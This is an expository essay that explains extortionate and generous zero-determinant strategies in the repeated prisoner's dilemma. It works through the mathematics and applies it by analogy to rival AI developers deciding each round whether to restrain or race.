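# Extortionate Strategies in Repeated Games and Restraint Between Rival AI Developers

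## The repeated choice between restraint and racing

An extortionate strategy is a rule for playing a repeated game that limits the other player to the smaller share of whatever the two gain by cooperating. William Press and Freeman Dyson proved in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent* (2012) that such rules exist in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, which economists and biologists have used for decades to study cooperation between self-interested parties. Until then, most people in the field had assumed that no simple strategy could force an unfair split on the other player.

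From a distance, rivalry between AI developers looks like the same sort of game. Suppose two companies, Lab A and Lab B, each decide every few months whether to hold back their next model for the sake of safety and lose some ground (restraint) or press ahead (racing). Each prefers mutual restraint to mutual racing, but does best by racing while the other holds back. Could Lab A make restraint serve Lab B's own interest, even on terms that favour Lab A? Or would Lab B respond to the unfair terms by racing, so that both lose whatever restraint they had?

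In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, publicly asked AI firms to slow down, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, who owns xAI, soon agreed, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, counted four labs that endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. A firm risks little by endorsing a slower pace, but if it slows down without knowing whether the others will, it may hand the lead to a firm that keeps going. The economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, name this as one obstacle to a slowdown.

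### A single round

The prisoner's dilemma represents that worry with four payoffs. Two players each choose, at the same time, whether to cooperate (here, restrain) or defect (here, race). T (temptation) is the payoff for racing against a restrained rival, R (reward) is the payoff to each when both restrain, P (punishment) is the payoff to each when both race, and S (sucker) is the payoff for restraint against a racing rival. The usual values are T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0.

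| | Lab B restrains | Lab B races |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab A restrains** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 5 |
| **Lab A races** | A gets 5, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

If Lab B restrains, Lab A gets 5 by racing and 3 by restraining. If Lab B races, Lab A gets 1 by racing and 0 by restraining. Lab A therefore does better by racing whatever Lab B does. The same is true for Lab B, so both race and each gets 1, although each would have gotten 3 if both had restrained. Mutual racing is the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning a pair of choices where neither lab can gain by changing only its own.

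The payoffs have no unit, and nobody has measured them for AI companies. The game is a prisoner's dilemma because T > R > P > S. For repeated play, Press and Dyson also require 2R > T + S, so that two players cannot do better by taking turns exploiting each other. With the usual values, taking turns gives each player an average of 2.5 a round, against 3 for mutual restraint.

People who favour racing often have the prisoner's dilemma in mind. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) identifies the claim that racing is each side's dominant strategy as central to their position, and rejects that claim. Whether the AI race has these payoffs is disputed, but this section begins with the prisoner's dilemma because the results on extortion start from it.

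### Why repetition makes restraint possible

Suppose the labs know they will face the choice exactly eight times. Both race in the eighth round because nothing follows it. Restraint in the seventh round therefore cannot be rewarded in the eighth, so both race in the seventh too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier round and to any known number of rounds, so the labs race every time, as they would in a single round.

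The result changes if neither lab knows which round will be the last. Let δ be the continuation probability, the chance that another round follows the present one. Suppose that Lab B, without announcing it, restrains until Lab A races and then races in every later round. If Lab A always restrains, it collects 3 in every round, for an expected total of 3/(1 − δ). If it races, it collects 5 once and then 1 in each later round, for an expected total of 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Restraint is at least as good for Lab A when δ is 1/2 or more. At that threshold the labs expect only two rounds in all, counting the present one, so the expected future can be short. Lab B must also be able to see that Lab A raced.

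In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) apply the same reasoning to two countries that choose between a baseline and an accelerated pace of development. One complication they raise is that the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AI that can replace people in most or all economically and militarily relevant tasks) might end the game for good.

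Repetition makes restraint possible but not certain. If both labs intend to race forever, neither gains by being the only one to stop, so permanent racing remains an equilibrium. There are also many equilibria between permanent racing and full restraint, in which the labs restrain some of the time and one does so more than the other. Game theorists call the general result the folk theorem. *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff* stresses that in most of these equilibria one player earns more than the other, because each would like to cooperate a little less than the other does. So two labs that escape constant racing can still fight over who holds back more.

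### Rules that remember one round

A lab that wants to reward restraint and punish racing needs a rule for doing so. The simplest ones look only at the previous round. A memory-one strategy consists of four probabilities of restraining: one for use after both sides restrained, one after the player restrained and the rival raced, one after the player raced and the rival restrained, and one after both raced. (It also needs an opening move, which makes no difference in the long run.) Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund (2012), in *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games*, write the four standard examples in this order:

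- Always race is (0, 0, 0, 0).
- Always restrain is (1, 1, 1, 1).
- Tit-for-tat, which opens with restraint and then copies the rival's last move, is (1, 0, 1, 0).
- Win-stay, lose-shift, whose user repeats a move that paid 5 or 3 and switches after a 1 or a 0, is (1, 0, 0, 1).

Suppose Lab B restrains for one round, races for two, then restrains for three, whatever Lab A does. Lab A tries each rule in turn, starting with restraint where the rule allows it.

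| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | A's total | B's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Lab B's script** | restrain | race | race | restrain | restrain | restrain | | |
| **A: always race** | race | race | race | race | race | race | 22 | 2 |
| **A: always restrain** | restrain | restrain | restrain | restrain | restrain | restrain | 12 | 22 |
| **A: tit-for-tat** | restrain | restrain | race | race | restrain | restrain | 15 | 15 |
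| **A: win-stay, lose-shift** | restrain | restrain | race | restrain | restrain | restrain | 13 | 18 |

Always race scores highest here only because Lab B's moves are fixed in advance. Against a Lab B that plays tit-for-tat, the same rule earns 5 in the first round and 1 in each of the next five, for a total of 10, while steady restraint would have earned 18. How these rules rank depends on the rival's strategy. Tit-for-tat won the computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran around 1980 against a varied field, although it can at best tie with the opponent it is facing. It won overall by getting other players to cooperate.

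Tit-for-tat works poorly when players make mistakes. Suppose both labs use it, and Lab A races once by accident or Lab B mistakes a harmless training run for racing. Lab B races in reply just as Lab A returns to restraint, then Lab A replies to that, and they keep alternating, averaging 2.5 each, until another accident breaks the cycle. Two labs that use win-stay, lose-shift recover quickly from the same slip. Lab A, having scored 5, races again, and Lab B, having scored 0, switches to racing. Both then score 1, so both switch back to restraint. However, win-stay, lose-shift is lenient towards a rival that always races. It shows restraint every second round, so the rival alternates between 5 and 1 and averages 3, the same as under mutual restraint.

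Press and Dyson prove that in an endlessly repeated game, a longer memory gives a lab no advantage over a rival that looks back only one round. Suppose Lab A reacts only to the last round, while Lab B also reacts to older ones. Lab B still chooses restraint with some average probability after each possible outcome of the last round. A memory-one strategy with those same probabilities would give both labs the same scores. Much of the theory can therefore describe each player with four numbers, the probabilities of restraint after each of the four possible outcomes.

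### The donation game

Many of the results on how strategies spread use a simpler version of the dilemma, the donation game. A player who cooperates gives up c so that the other player receives a larger benefit b. The payoffs are therefore T = b, R = b − c, P = 0 and S = −c. With b = 3 and c = 1, they are 3, 2, 0 and −1. For AI labs, b would be the reduction in danger and pressure that one lab's restraint gives the other, and c would be the competitive position the restrained lab loses.

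In the donation game, a lab gives up the same amount by restraining whatever its rival does. Under the usual values 5, 3, 1, 0, racing gains a lab 2 when its rival restrains but only 1 when its rival races. The donation game also has a simpler condition for lasting restraint. Against a rival who plays tit-for-tat, a lab does at least as well by restraining as by racing whenever δ is at least c/b, here one third. The values below are 5, 3, 1, 0 unless stated otherwise.

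### Two meanings of extortion

*Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma* (Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski, 2014) defines the ordinary sense of extortion as gaining advantages "through explicit forces and threats". Someone threatens harm unless a demand is met. Fudenberg and Koh mention two AI policy proposals that come close to this. Both would sustain cooperation between the United States and China through the threat of sabotaging or destroying a rival's data centres.

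Extortion in the technical sense involves no spoken threat. An extortioner in a repeated game reciprocates like a tit-for-tat player, but with a bias in her own favour. For the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1, Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund's formula gives one extortionate rule under which a player races whenever the rival has just raced, and restrains five times out of seven when the rival has just restrained. A rival who always restrains against this rule earns about 1.14 a round, while the extortioner earns about 2.29, twice as much. If she played tit-for-tat instead, each would earn 2. The rival could protest by racing in every round, but then both would end up with 0. His best reply is to always restrain, even though he earns less than she does.

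The ratio of two is the extortion factor, written χ (chi), and Press and Dyson made the surprising discovery that the extortioner can hold it fixed however the rival plays. The rival may not even notice, because, as Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski observe, no single selfish move gives an extortioner away and the unfairness builds up only over many rounds. If the rival does work out the strategy, the two meanings of "extortion" become more alike, because he then faces something like an ultimatum in which he must accept a poor share or hurt both sides.

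The extortioner in this example races in two rounds out of seven even when her rival never does. If a developer used such a rule successfully, its rival would be fully restrained but the developer only partly so, which is safer than both labs racing but less safe than both holding back.

### Who the players are, and how far the comparison goes

The players could be companies or governments. Fudenberg and Koh model two profit-maximising firms and think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China. Abraham and colleagues model two countries and assume that governments guide the pace of the companies inside them. Root's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), also for RAND, models the United States and China, starting from a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. The difference matters because a company answers to investors and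 can lose its staff to a competitor within weeks, while a government can bind several labs at once but may change its policy after an election.

Applying the theory of extortion to AI developers is an analogy. Press and Dyson's theorem holds for two players with two moves, fixed payoffs and no known last round. There are more than two AI developers, they can choose any speed between pausing and racing, and they do not know their own payoffs, let alone their rivals'. The laboratory evidence comes from people in a very different position. Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski's subjects, for instance, were recruited from a first-year biology course and earned about twenty euros each. Nobody appears to have tested extortionate strategies on AI developers, so any claim about how such strategies would affect a race between labs depends on how well the game fits that race.

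There are three positions on whether extortion can force restraint between rival AI developers. The first is that it can, because a rival who cares only about his own score does best against an extortioner by cooperating in every round. The second is that generous strategies outlast extortionate ones. Two extortioners who meet hold each other to the payoff for mutual racing, people resent unfair terms enough to lower their own score to refuse them, and forgiving strategies take over in simulated populations such as those in *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Stewart and Plotkin, 2013). *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) and the essay *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* take the third position, that the AI race is a different game. They argue that the danger of a shared catastrophe can make restraint each side's best reply to restraint, so the two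 sides lack assurance about each other.

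## How one player can tie the two scores together

The hope that extortion could force restraint rests on a theorem that Press and Dyson proved with undergraduate linear algebra. A player who sets her four probabilities correctly can fix a straight-line relation between her own average score and her rival's, whatever he does. The mathematician Mike Shulman wrote *Zero-Determinant Strategies in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2012) mainly to correct the hype around the result, but he found it "simply astounding" that such a simple analysis had taken decades to appear.

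### From two rules to two scores

Lab A is the player Press and Dyson call X, and Lab B is the one they call Y. Lab A's memory-one rule is p = (p₁, p₂, p₃, p₄), the probabilities that it shows restraint after a round in which both labs did, only A did, only B did, or both raced. Lab B's rule is q = (q₁, q₂, q₃, q₄), listed from B's point of view, so B uses q₂ after a round in which only B showed restraint and q₃ after one in which only A did.

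The labs choose at the same time, so the chance of each next outcome is a product of one probability from each lab. Together these products make up the transition matrix:

| Last round | Next: both restrain | Next: only A restrains | Next: only B restrains | Next: both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Both restrained** | p₁q₁ | p₁(1 − q₁) | (1 − p₁)q₁ | (1 − p₁)(1 − q₁) |
| **Only A restrained** | p₂q₃ | p₂(1 − q₃) | (1 − p₂)q₃ | (1 − p₂)(1 − q₃) |
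| **Only B restrained** | p₃q₂ | p₃(1 − q₂) | (1 − p₃)q₂ | (1 − p₃)(1 − q₂) |
| **Both raced** | p₄q₄ | p₄(1 − q₄) | (1 − p₄)q₄ | (1 − p₄)(1 − q₄) |

If both labs keep to their rules, the share of rounds that end in each outcome normally settles down. Call the four long-run shares v₁, v₂, v₃ and v₄. They are the shares that one more round leaves unchanged: multiplying them by the matrix gives the same four numbers back. Each lab's average score then follows from its payoffs:

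- s_X = 3v₁ + 0v₂ + 5v₃ + 1v₄
- s_Y = 3v₁ + 5v₂ + 0v₃ + 1v₄

Both scores depend on all eight probabilities, so it looks as if Lab A could never settle anything alone.

### The column that Lab A controls

Press and Dyson's proof rearranges this calculation so that Lab A's probabilities appear by themselves in one place. It uses the determinant, a number that can be computed from any square table of numbers. Adding one column to another leaves the determinant unchanged, and the determinant is zero if one column is a multiple of another.

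Subtracting 1 from each diagonal entry of the transition matrix gives a new matrix. The long-run shares multiplied by this matrix give zero, so its determinant is zero. Cramer's rule, a standard result on systems of linear equations, then gives the shares up to a common scale factor. Each outcome's share is proportional to the determinant of the three-by-three matrix left after removing the fourth column and that outcome's row, with a plus or minus sign.

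Next add the first column to the second and to the third. In the top row, the second entry becomes (p₁q₁ − 1) + p₁(1 − q₁), which is p₁ − 1. Lab B's probability has dropped out, and the same thing happens in every other row. In the third column it is Lab A's probabilities that drop out. Finally, put any four numbers f₁ to f₄ in the last column:

| Outcome | Column 1 | Column 2: A alone | Column 3: B alone | Column 4 |
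|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Both restrain** | p₁q₁ − 1 | p₁ − 1 | q₁ − 1 | f₁ |
| **Only A restrains** | p₂q₃ | p₂ − 1 | q₃ | f₂ |
| **Only B restrains** | p₃q₂ | p₃ | q₂ − 1 | f₃ |
| **Both race** | p₄q₄ | p₄ | q₄ | f₄ |

The determinant of this table, D(p, q, f), equals f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + f₃v₃ + f₄v₄ times the unknown scale factor. Let S_X = (3, 0, 5, 1) be the list of Lab A's payoffs, S_Y = (3, 5, 0, 1) the list of Lab B's, and **1** = (1, 1, 1, 1). With S_X in the last column the determinant is Lab A's score times the scale factor. With **1** there it is the scale factor alone, because the shares add up to one. Dividing gives the scores:

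- s_X = D(p, q, S_X) / D(p, q, **1**)
- s_Y = D(p, q, S_Y) / D(p, q, **1**)

The same works for any weighted sum of the two scores plus a constant:

αs_X + βs_Y + γ = D(p, q, αS_X + βS_Y + γ**1**) / D(p, q, **1**)

Lab A can now choose its probabilities so that the second column, (p₁ − 1, p₂ − 1, p₃, p₄), is a multiple of αS_X + βS_Y + γ**1**. Two columns of the upper determinant are then proportional, so it is zero for every q, and

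αs_X + βs_Y + γ = 0.

This is why it is called a zero-determinant strategy. Lab A needs four numbers between 0 and 1 that satisfy the equations, and for many choices of α, β and γ none exist. For example, Lab A cannot fix its own score, because the only rule that solves the equations in that case is (1, 1, 0, 0), which repeats its opening move forever.

### Why a longer memory does not free the rival

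Hilbe and colleagues give a proof without determinants in an appendix to their 2012 paper on the evolution of extortion, and it shows why Lab B is stuck. Each entry in Lab A's column is A's chance of restraint under its rule minus its chance if it repeated its last move. If A has just shown restraint, the entry is p₁ − 1 or p₂ − 1, which is minus the chance that A switches to racing. If A has just raced, the entry is p₃ or p₄, the chance that A switches to restraint. Averaged over many rounds, the column therefore gives A's rate of switching to restraint minus its rate of switching to racing.

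Lab A cannot switch out of restraint twice without switching back in between, so the number of switches out and the number of switches back never differ by more than one. That difference, divided by the number of rounds, shrinks to zero as the game goes on. If Lab A has made the column equal to αS_X + βS_Y + γ**1**, the average of that combination of payoffs also shrinks to zero.

This count holds however Lab B makes its choices, even if B remembers the last thousand rounds, follows a calendar or changes its probabilities every round. Press and Dyson cover the last case with an averaging argument like the one they use for longer memories.

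Earlier proofs for endless games assumed that the long-run shares settle, but a rival can prevent that by restraining and racing in alternate blocks, each three times as long as the one before. Ueda (2026) proved in *Performance of Zero-determinant Strategies in Repeated Games without Discounting* that the relation holds even then. He also proved that the expected running total of αs_X + βs_Y + γ stays within a fixed distance of zero, however long the game lasts.

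Lab B keeps one freedom. The equation describes a line, and B's behaviour decides where on that line the two scores end up.

### A baseline and a multiple

The lines that matter most for restraint have the form

s_X − O = χ(s_Y − O),

where O is a baseline score and χ is at least 1. Lab A's distance from the baseline is χ times Lab B's. To enforce this, Lab A sets its column equal to φ[(S_X − O) − χ(S_Y − O)], where φ is a small positive number that scales all four entries together.

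The first and last probabilities show what the baseline does:

- p₁ = 1 − φ(χ − 1)(R − O)
- p₄ = φ(χ − 1)(O − P)

When χ is above 1, O cannot exceed R, because p₁ would then exceed 1. O also cannot fall below P, because p₄ would then be negative.

Extortion sets the baseline to its lowest value, O = P. The user never restrains after mutual racing (p₄ = 0) and sometimes races after mutual restraint (p₁ < 1). Both scores are then at least P, and the user takes the larger share of any gain above P. Generosity sets the baseline to its highest value, O = R. The user always restrains after mutual restraint (p₁ = 1) and sometimes restrains after mutual racing (p₄ > 0). Both scores are then at most R, and the user takes the larger share of any loss below R. At χ = 1 the baseline cancels out and the equation becomes s_X = s_Y, which tit-for-tat enforces.

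Hilbe, Nowak and Traulsen (2013), in *Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance*, give the baseline a second meaning, as the score the user would get against a copy of herself. They describe the line by its slope, 1/χ. *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* uses the letter χ for that slope, so larger values of χ in that paper mean fairer terms.

### Extortion with a factor of three

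Take O = 1 and χ = 3. After the four outcomes, Lab A's payoff exceeds 1 by 2, −1, 4 and 0, and Lab B's by 2, 4, −1 and 0. Subtracting three times the second list from the first gives −4, −13, 7 and 0. The scale φ can be anything up to 1/13, since a larger value would make p₂ negative. Press and Dyson take the midpoint, 1/26, which gives

p = (11/13, 1/2, 7/26, 0).

Suppose Lab B always restrains. Lab A then races with probability 2/13 after a round in which it restrained, and restrains with probability 7/26 after a round in which it raced. Over many rounds, A switches equally often in each direction, so it restrains in 7 rounds out of 11. Lab A's average payoff is (7 × 3 + 4 × 5)/11, or 3.73, and Lab B's is (7 × 3 + 4 × 0)/11, or 1.91. Lab A's average exceeds the mutual-racing payoff of 1 by 2.73 and Lab B's by 0.91, a ratio of three.

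The ratio stays the same against rivals who behave quite differently:

| What Lab B does | A's average score | B's average score |
|---|---|---|
| Always restrains | 3.73 | 1.91 |
| Restrains and races in turn, ignoring A | 2.62 | 1.54 |
| Tosses a coin each round | 2.56 | 1.52 |
| Plays win-stay, lose-shift | 2.36 | 1.45 |
| Plays tit-for-tat | 1 | 1 |
| Races only after A has raced twice in a row | 1 | 1 |
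| Always races | 1 | 1 |

Tit-for-tat ends at 1 because the two scores must be equal, and their gains above the baseline must also be in the ratio three to one. Both conditions can hold only when each score is at the baseline. The next rule in the table looks back two rounds, but its longer memory doesn't improve its score.

The two labs' scores rise together along the line, so Lab B does best at the top of the table. The line ends where Lab B restrains in every round, since no combination of moves gives both labs more at that ratio. Press and Dyson concluded that a rival who cares only about his own score will end up restraining in every round.

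Against a fully restrained rival, Lab A restrains itself in a share (4 + χ)/(2 + 3χ) of rounds, which depends on how much it demands (χ) but not on φ.

| Extortion factor χ | Rounds in which A restrains | A's average score | B's average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 75% | 3.5 | 2.25 |
| 3 | 64% | 3.73 | 1.91 |
| 5 | 53% | 3.94 | 1.59 |
| 10 | 44% | 4.13 | 1.31 |
| Limit of very large χ | 33% | 4.33 | 1 |

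Raising the factor from 3 to 10 increases Lab A's payoff by 0.40 a round and reduces Lab B's by 0.60. Lab A also races more often, and Lab B ends up only 0.31 a round better off than if it had raced throughout. As the factor grows without bound, Lab B's incentive to restrain itself shrinks to zero.

These numbers depend on Lab A knowing the payoffs. Suppose mutual racing is worth 2 to Lab B instead of 1, perhaps because Lab B worries less about the danger, while Lab A keeps its rule of (11/13, 1/2, 7/26, 0). Constant restraint still gives Lab B 1.91, but constant racing now gives it 2, so Lab A's rule no longer makes restraint the better choice for Lab B.

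### Extortion as a running account

The four probabilities work like a running tally of Lab A's gains above 1 minus three times Lab B's. When Lab A races, the tally rises by 7 if Lab B restrains and stays the same if Lab B races. When Lab A restrains, the tally falls by 4 if Lab B restrains and by 13 if Lab B races. Lab A can therefore push the tally back towards zero by racing when it is negative and restraining when it is positive.

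By Ueda's bound, the probabilities always keep the expected tally within 26 points of zero when φ = 1/26, and within 13 when φ = 1/13. A smaller φ gives the same long-run ratio, but the expected tally can drift further from zero because Lab A changes its move less often.

Lab A could also keep the tally openly and choose its moves without randomizing. Ueda (2026) studies rules of this kind in *Feedback autocratic strategies in stochastic games* and compares them to feedback control in engineering. Here, Lab A would race whenever the tally is at or below zero and restrain whenever it is above. Against a rival that always restrains, the tally would go from 0 to 7, then to 3, −1, 6, 2, −2, 5, 1, −3, 4 and back to 0. Lab A restrains in exactly seven rounds of this eleven-round cycle, the same share as before. Whatever Lab B does, the tally stays between −12 and 7.

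### Generosity with the same factor

For the generous counterpart take O = 3 and χ = 3. The same subtraction now gives 0, −9, 11 and 4, and with φ = 1/11 the rule is

p = (1, 2/11, 1, 4/11).

Shulman gives this rule for any χ. The player using it restrains with probability (χ − 1)/(3χ + 2) after being the only one to restrain, and with twice that probability after both players raced. She always restrains after both players restrained, or after she raced and her rival restrained.

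If Lab B always restrains, Lab A, the generous lab, soon restrains in every round too, and both earn 3. If Lab B always races, Lab A restrains in 4 rounds out of 13 and earns 9/13, or 0.69, while Lab B earns 29/13, or 2.23. Lab A falls 2.31 short of the payoff for mutual restraint, again three times Lab B's shortfall of 0.77.

Lab B therefore scores less by constantly racing than it would by showing restraint, even against a lab that forgives. A single lapse also lowers its score. If Lab B races once after a long spell of mutual restraint and then returns to restraint, it scores 5 in the first round and 0.55 on average in the second, for a total of 5.55 instead of 6. Lab A loses 1.36 over the same two rounds, three times as much as Lab B.

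If the rival never reforms, forgiveness leaves Lab A with an average of 0.69, below the 1 it could secure by always racing. A higher χ also weakens the deterrent. At χ = 10, a rival that always races earns 2.76, and its score approaches 3 as χ grows, so it gives up almost nothing by racing.

### What happens when two such rules meet

If both labs use rules of this kind, both equations hold, and the two scores are given by the point where the lines cross. Hilbe, Nowak and Traulsen show that two players with the same baseline both end up scoring that baseline, whatever their factors. Two generous labs end up with 3 each, even if they start by racing.

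Two extortioners both end up at P, because each always races after a round in which both raced, so mutual racing never ends once it starts. If both use the rule (11/13, 1/2, 7/26, 0) and have just restrained together, mutual racing starts about seven rounds later on average. Before then they may restrain quite often, so observing the two labs only briefly could give a misleadingly hopeful picture.

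When an extortioner meets a generous player and both use a factor of three, the lines cross at scores of 2.5 for the extortioner and 1.5 for the generous player. The generous player would have earned 1.91 if she had always shown restraint, so her mild punishments lower her own score as well as the extortioner's.

### Setting the rival's score

Setting α to zero removes Lab A's score from the equation and leaves a condition on Lab B's alone. The resulting rules, called equalizers, give the rival the same average whatever he does. Boerlijst, Nowak and Sigmund had found them in 1997, fifteen years before Press and Dyson's paper. Press and Dyson's formula for the rival's score is

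s_Y = [(1 − p₁)P + p₄R] / [(1 − p₁) + p₄].

This is a weighted average of P and R, so Lab A can set Lab B's score to any value from 1 to 3. Shulman explains that Lab B can always secure at least 1 by racing throughout, so no rule can hold its score lower. If Lab B restrains throughout, it can never get more than 3, so no rule can guarantee it more.

Ueda's example sets the rival's score at 2 with p = (2/3, 0, 2/3, 1/3). If Lab B always restrains, it earns 2 and Lab A earns 3.67. If Lab B always races, it still earns 2, but Lab A earns 0.75. Ueda simulated this rule a million times against a rival who chose at random, and the rival's expected total stayed within 3 points of 2 per round, as predicted.

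An equalizer gives Lab B no reason to prefer restraint or racing, but it can still be useful if Lab A changes the setting as the game goes on. Press and Dyson point out that a player could raise or lower the rival's score based on anything in the rival's last thousand moves. A lab could hold its rival's score near 3 after a long record of restraint and near 1 after a long record of racing. It would have to change the setting slowly, because a rival's habits show only over many rounds. By then the rival may be adjusting too.

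Two labs that both know the method could also negotiate, an option Press and Dyson describe. Each could fix the other's score at 3, for instance with the rule (1, 1/3, 1, 2/3). Neither could then gain by racing, since neither could influence its own score.

### What later work has generalised

Work from 2025 and 2026 relaxes the theorem's conditions one at a time, and in some cases the control weakens.

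Memory matters as little for the controlling player as for the rival. Dimou and McAvoy (2025), in *Expectation-enforcing strategies for repeated games*, determine exactly which relations between payoffs one player can enforce with a strategy of any complexity. They prove that she can enforce every one of them with a simple rule based on the rival's last move and the probabilities she used to choose her own last move. Their results cover games with more than two moves, which suits labs that can choose among many speeds. They also cover games that may end after any round, in which a player can enforce fewer relations when the expected future is shorter. A computer can quickly check whether a given relation can be enforced.

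Dimou and McAvoy also show that the link between the two scores depends on the payoffs. They mixed tit-for-tat with constant racing in different proportions and played each mixture against ten thousand random opponents. In a donation game, the pairs of scores fell on a line for every mixture. With the payoffs 5, 3, 1, 0, they generally spread out over an area. Adding some extra racing to tit-for-tat is therefore extortionate in the exact sense only in the donation game.

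*Autocratic strategies in Cournot oligopoly game* (2025) also extends the theory beyond two players, to firms that compete by choosing how much to produce. The condition for control resembles the one behind the running account. A firm needs one action that never lowers the value it wants to control and another that never raises it, whatever the other firms do. *On the existence of fair zero-determinant strategies in the periodic prisoner's dilemma* (Nakamura and Ueda, 2026) lists this market among the games in which a player can hold her payoff equal to the average of her opponents'.

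Equalising the scores is harder when circumstances change. Nakamura and Ueda study a game that alternates between two payoff tables. The players' positions are reversed from one table to the other, and only the average of the two is a symmetric prisoner's dilemma. In this game, a strategy that equalises the scores does not always exist, and tit-for-tat does not always equalise them. Two labs that take turns leading might be in a similar position. Ueda's feedback rules extend to games in which the players' own moves change the circumstances. In one of his examples, if either player races, both end up in a bad state, and only mutual restraint returns them to a good one. One player can still equalise the scores in that game by tracking the running difference between them. His proof assumes that the current state and the players' moves fully determine the next state.

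A player's private attitudes can also make exact control impossible. *Positive and Negative Determinant Strategies in Repeated Games with Behavior-Value Inconsistency* (Liu, Wang and Wu, 2026) models a player who incurs a penalty whenever her move goes against an attitude her rival cannot see. A lab whose staff object to racing might incur such a penalty when it races. With these penalties, no zero-determinant strategy exists. If the penalty for restraining when she would rather race differs enough from the penalty for racing when she would rather restrain, she can still keep a combination of the two scores above zero, or below it. For example, she can ensure that she earns more than her rival, but not that she earns exactly three times his gain.

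## The case that extortion can force restraint

A lab that wants its rival to slow down normally needs an agreement, a law or some concern for safety on the rival's part. An extortionate rule works without these, on a rival that is selfish and indifferent to the danger. It also benefits its user, Lab A, whose average payoff never falls below Lab B's and exceeds the payoff for mutual restraint once Lab B restrains in every round. A lab that fears losing the lead if it slows down alone therefore takes much less risk with this rule than with unconditional restraint.

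### A rival that looks only at its own score

Press and Dyson call a player "evolutionary" if he keeps adjusting his strategy to raise his own score without considering what the other player is trying to do. Such a lab might speed up or slow down a little each quarter, see which worked better, and continue in that direction.

Suppose Lab A uses the harshest rule with a factor of 2, p = (7/9, 0, 2/3, 0). It always races after a round in which Lab B raced. It shows restraint with probability 7/9 if both labs did so in the previous round, and with probability 2/3 if only Lab B did.

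Both labs start by racing, so each earns 1 per round. Lab B then tries one round of restraint and goes back to racing. It earns 0 in the round of restraint, a loss of 1. In the next round Lab A restrains with probability 2/3, in which case Lab B earns 5 instead of 1. Its expected gain in that round is 2.67, so the experiment leaves it 1.67 better off on average. If Lab B restrains in every second round, it averages 1.83 per round, and if it restrains in every round, it averages 2.25. Lab B can therefore reach full restraint by trial and error, without Lab A having to explain its strategy.

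Press and Dyson give a general formula for the gain from that first step:

(T − S)(S + T − 2P) / [(P − S) + χ(T − P)]

With the usual payoffs this is 15/(1 + 4χ), which comes to 1.67 at a factor of 2, 0.71 at 5 and 0.37 at 10, so a greedier extortioner gives her rival a weaker reason to start. The formula also turns negative if P is more than halfway from S to T, which here would mean that mutual racing was worth more than 2.5 to each lab. A first cautious step towards restraint would then lower Lab B's score, and Lab B might never take another. Labs that see little danger in racing could be in this position.

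Press and Dyson simulated an adapting rival against an extortioner with a factor of 5 to see whether he would come to cooperate fully. He changed his four probabilities of cooperating in small steps, each of which raised his score slightly. They plotted ten runs, which differed in how easily he could change each probability. In all ten, and in a much larger number that they did not plot, the extortioner reached her maximum score of 3.94 while he ended up with 1.59. They thought this probably always happens but had not proved it. The plotted runs cover about 2,000 steps. A lab that reviews its pace every quarter will make far fewer adjustments, although it could make bigger ones.

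In the online discussion *On "Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Contains Strategies That Dominate Any Evolutionary Opponent"* (2012), Karl Sigmund and Martin Nowak, two pioneers of evolutionary game theory, objected to the word "evolutionary." They pointed out that evolution happens to a population, while Press and Dyson's opponent only adapts. If anything, this makes the result more relevant to AI developers, because two large labs that watch each other year after year look more like a pair of adapting players than like a population in which successful strategies spread.

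### What the rule would mean for a developer

Suppose each round lasts three months and Lab B has adapted fully. With an extortion factor of 2, the two labs choose restraint in seven of every eight decisions, compared with none if both race. A lower factor produces more restraint. With a factor of 1.5, Lab A holds back about 85% of the time instead of 75%, and average payoffs are 3.31 for Lab A and 2.54 for Lab B.

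The rule also deters single lapses. If Lab B races once while Lab A is restrained, Lab B gains 2 in that round. Lab A then races in the next round, and Lab B ends up with a net loss of 0.63. If Lab B lapses in a round when Lab A is racing, it loses 1.25. In both cases, Lab A loses twice as much as Lab B.

Two governments could play the same game by choosing how tightly to limit their own companies. The government using the extortionate rule would let its companies race in some quarters even when the other side had held back, and would always let them race in the quarter after the other side raced. Neither government would have to sign an agreement, but each would have to be able to tell what the other had done.

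### A rival that works out the rule

Strategists at a large AI company would probably ask why the other lab behaves as it does. Press and Dyson say that a player has a "theory of mind" about his opponent if he treats her as someone with a strategy that she might change in response to his. For him, the repeated prisoner's dilemma becomes an ultimatum game, in which one person proposes how to divide a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the second person rejects it, neither gets anything.

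Lab B's rejection would consist of racing until the terms improve. Suppose Lab A can either insist on a factor of 2 or switch to tit-for-tat, and Lab B can either restrain on any terms or restrain only on equal ones. The long-run averages are then:

| | Lab B restrains on any terms | Lab B restrains only on equal terms |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab A insists on a factor of 2** | A gets 3.5, B gets 2.25 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |
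| **Lab A switches to tit-for-tat** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 3, B gets 3 |

If Lab A is certain to insist, Lab B does better by accepting, getting 2.25 instead of 1. If Lab B is certain to refuse, Lab A does better by switching, getting 3 instead of 1. Either outcome is stable once both labs expect it.

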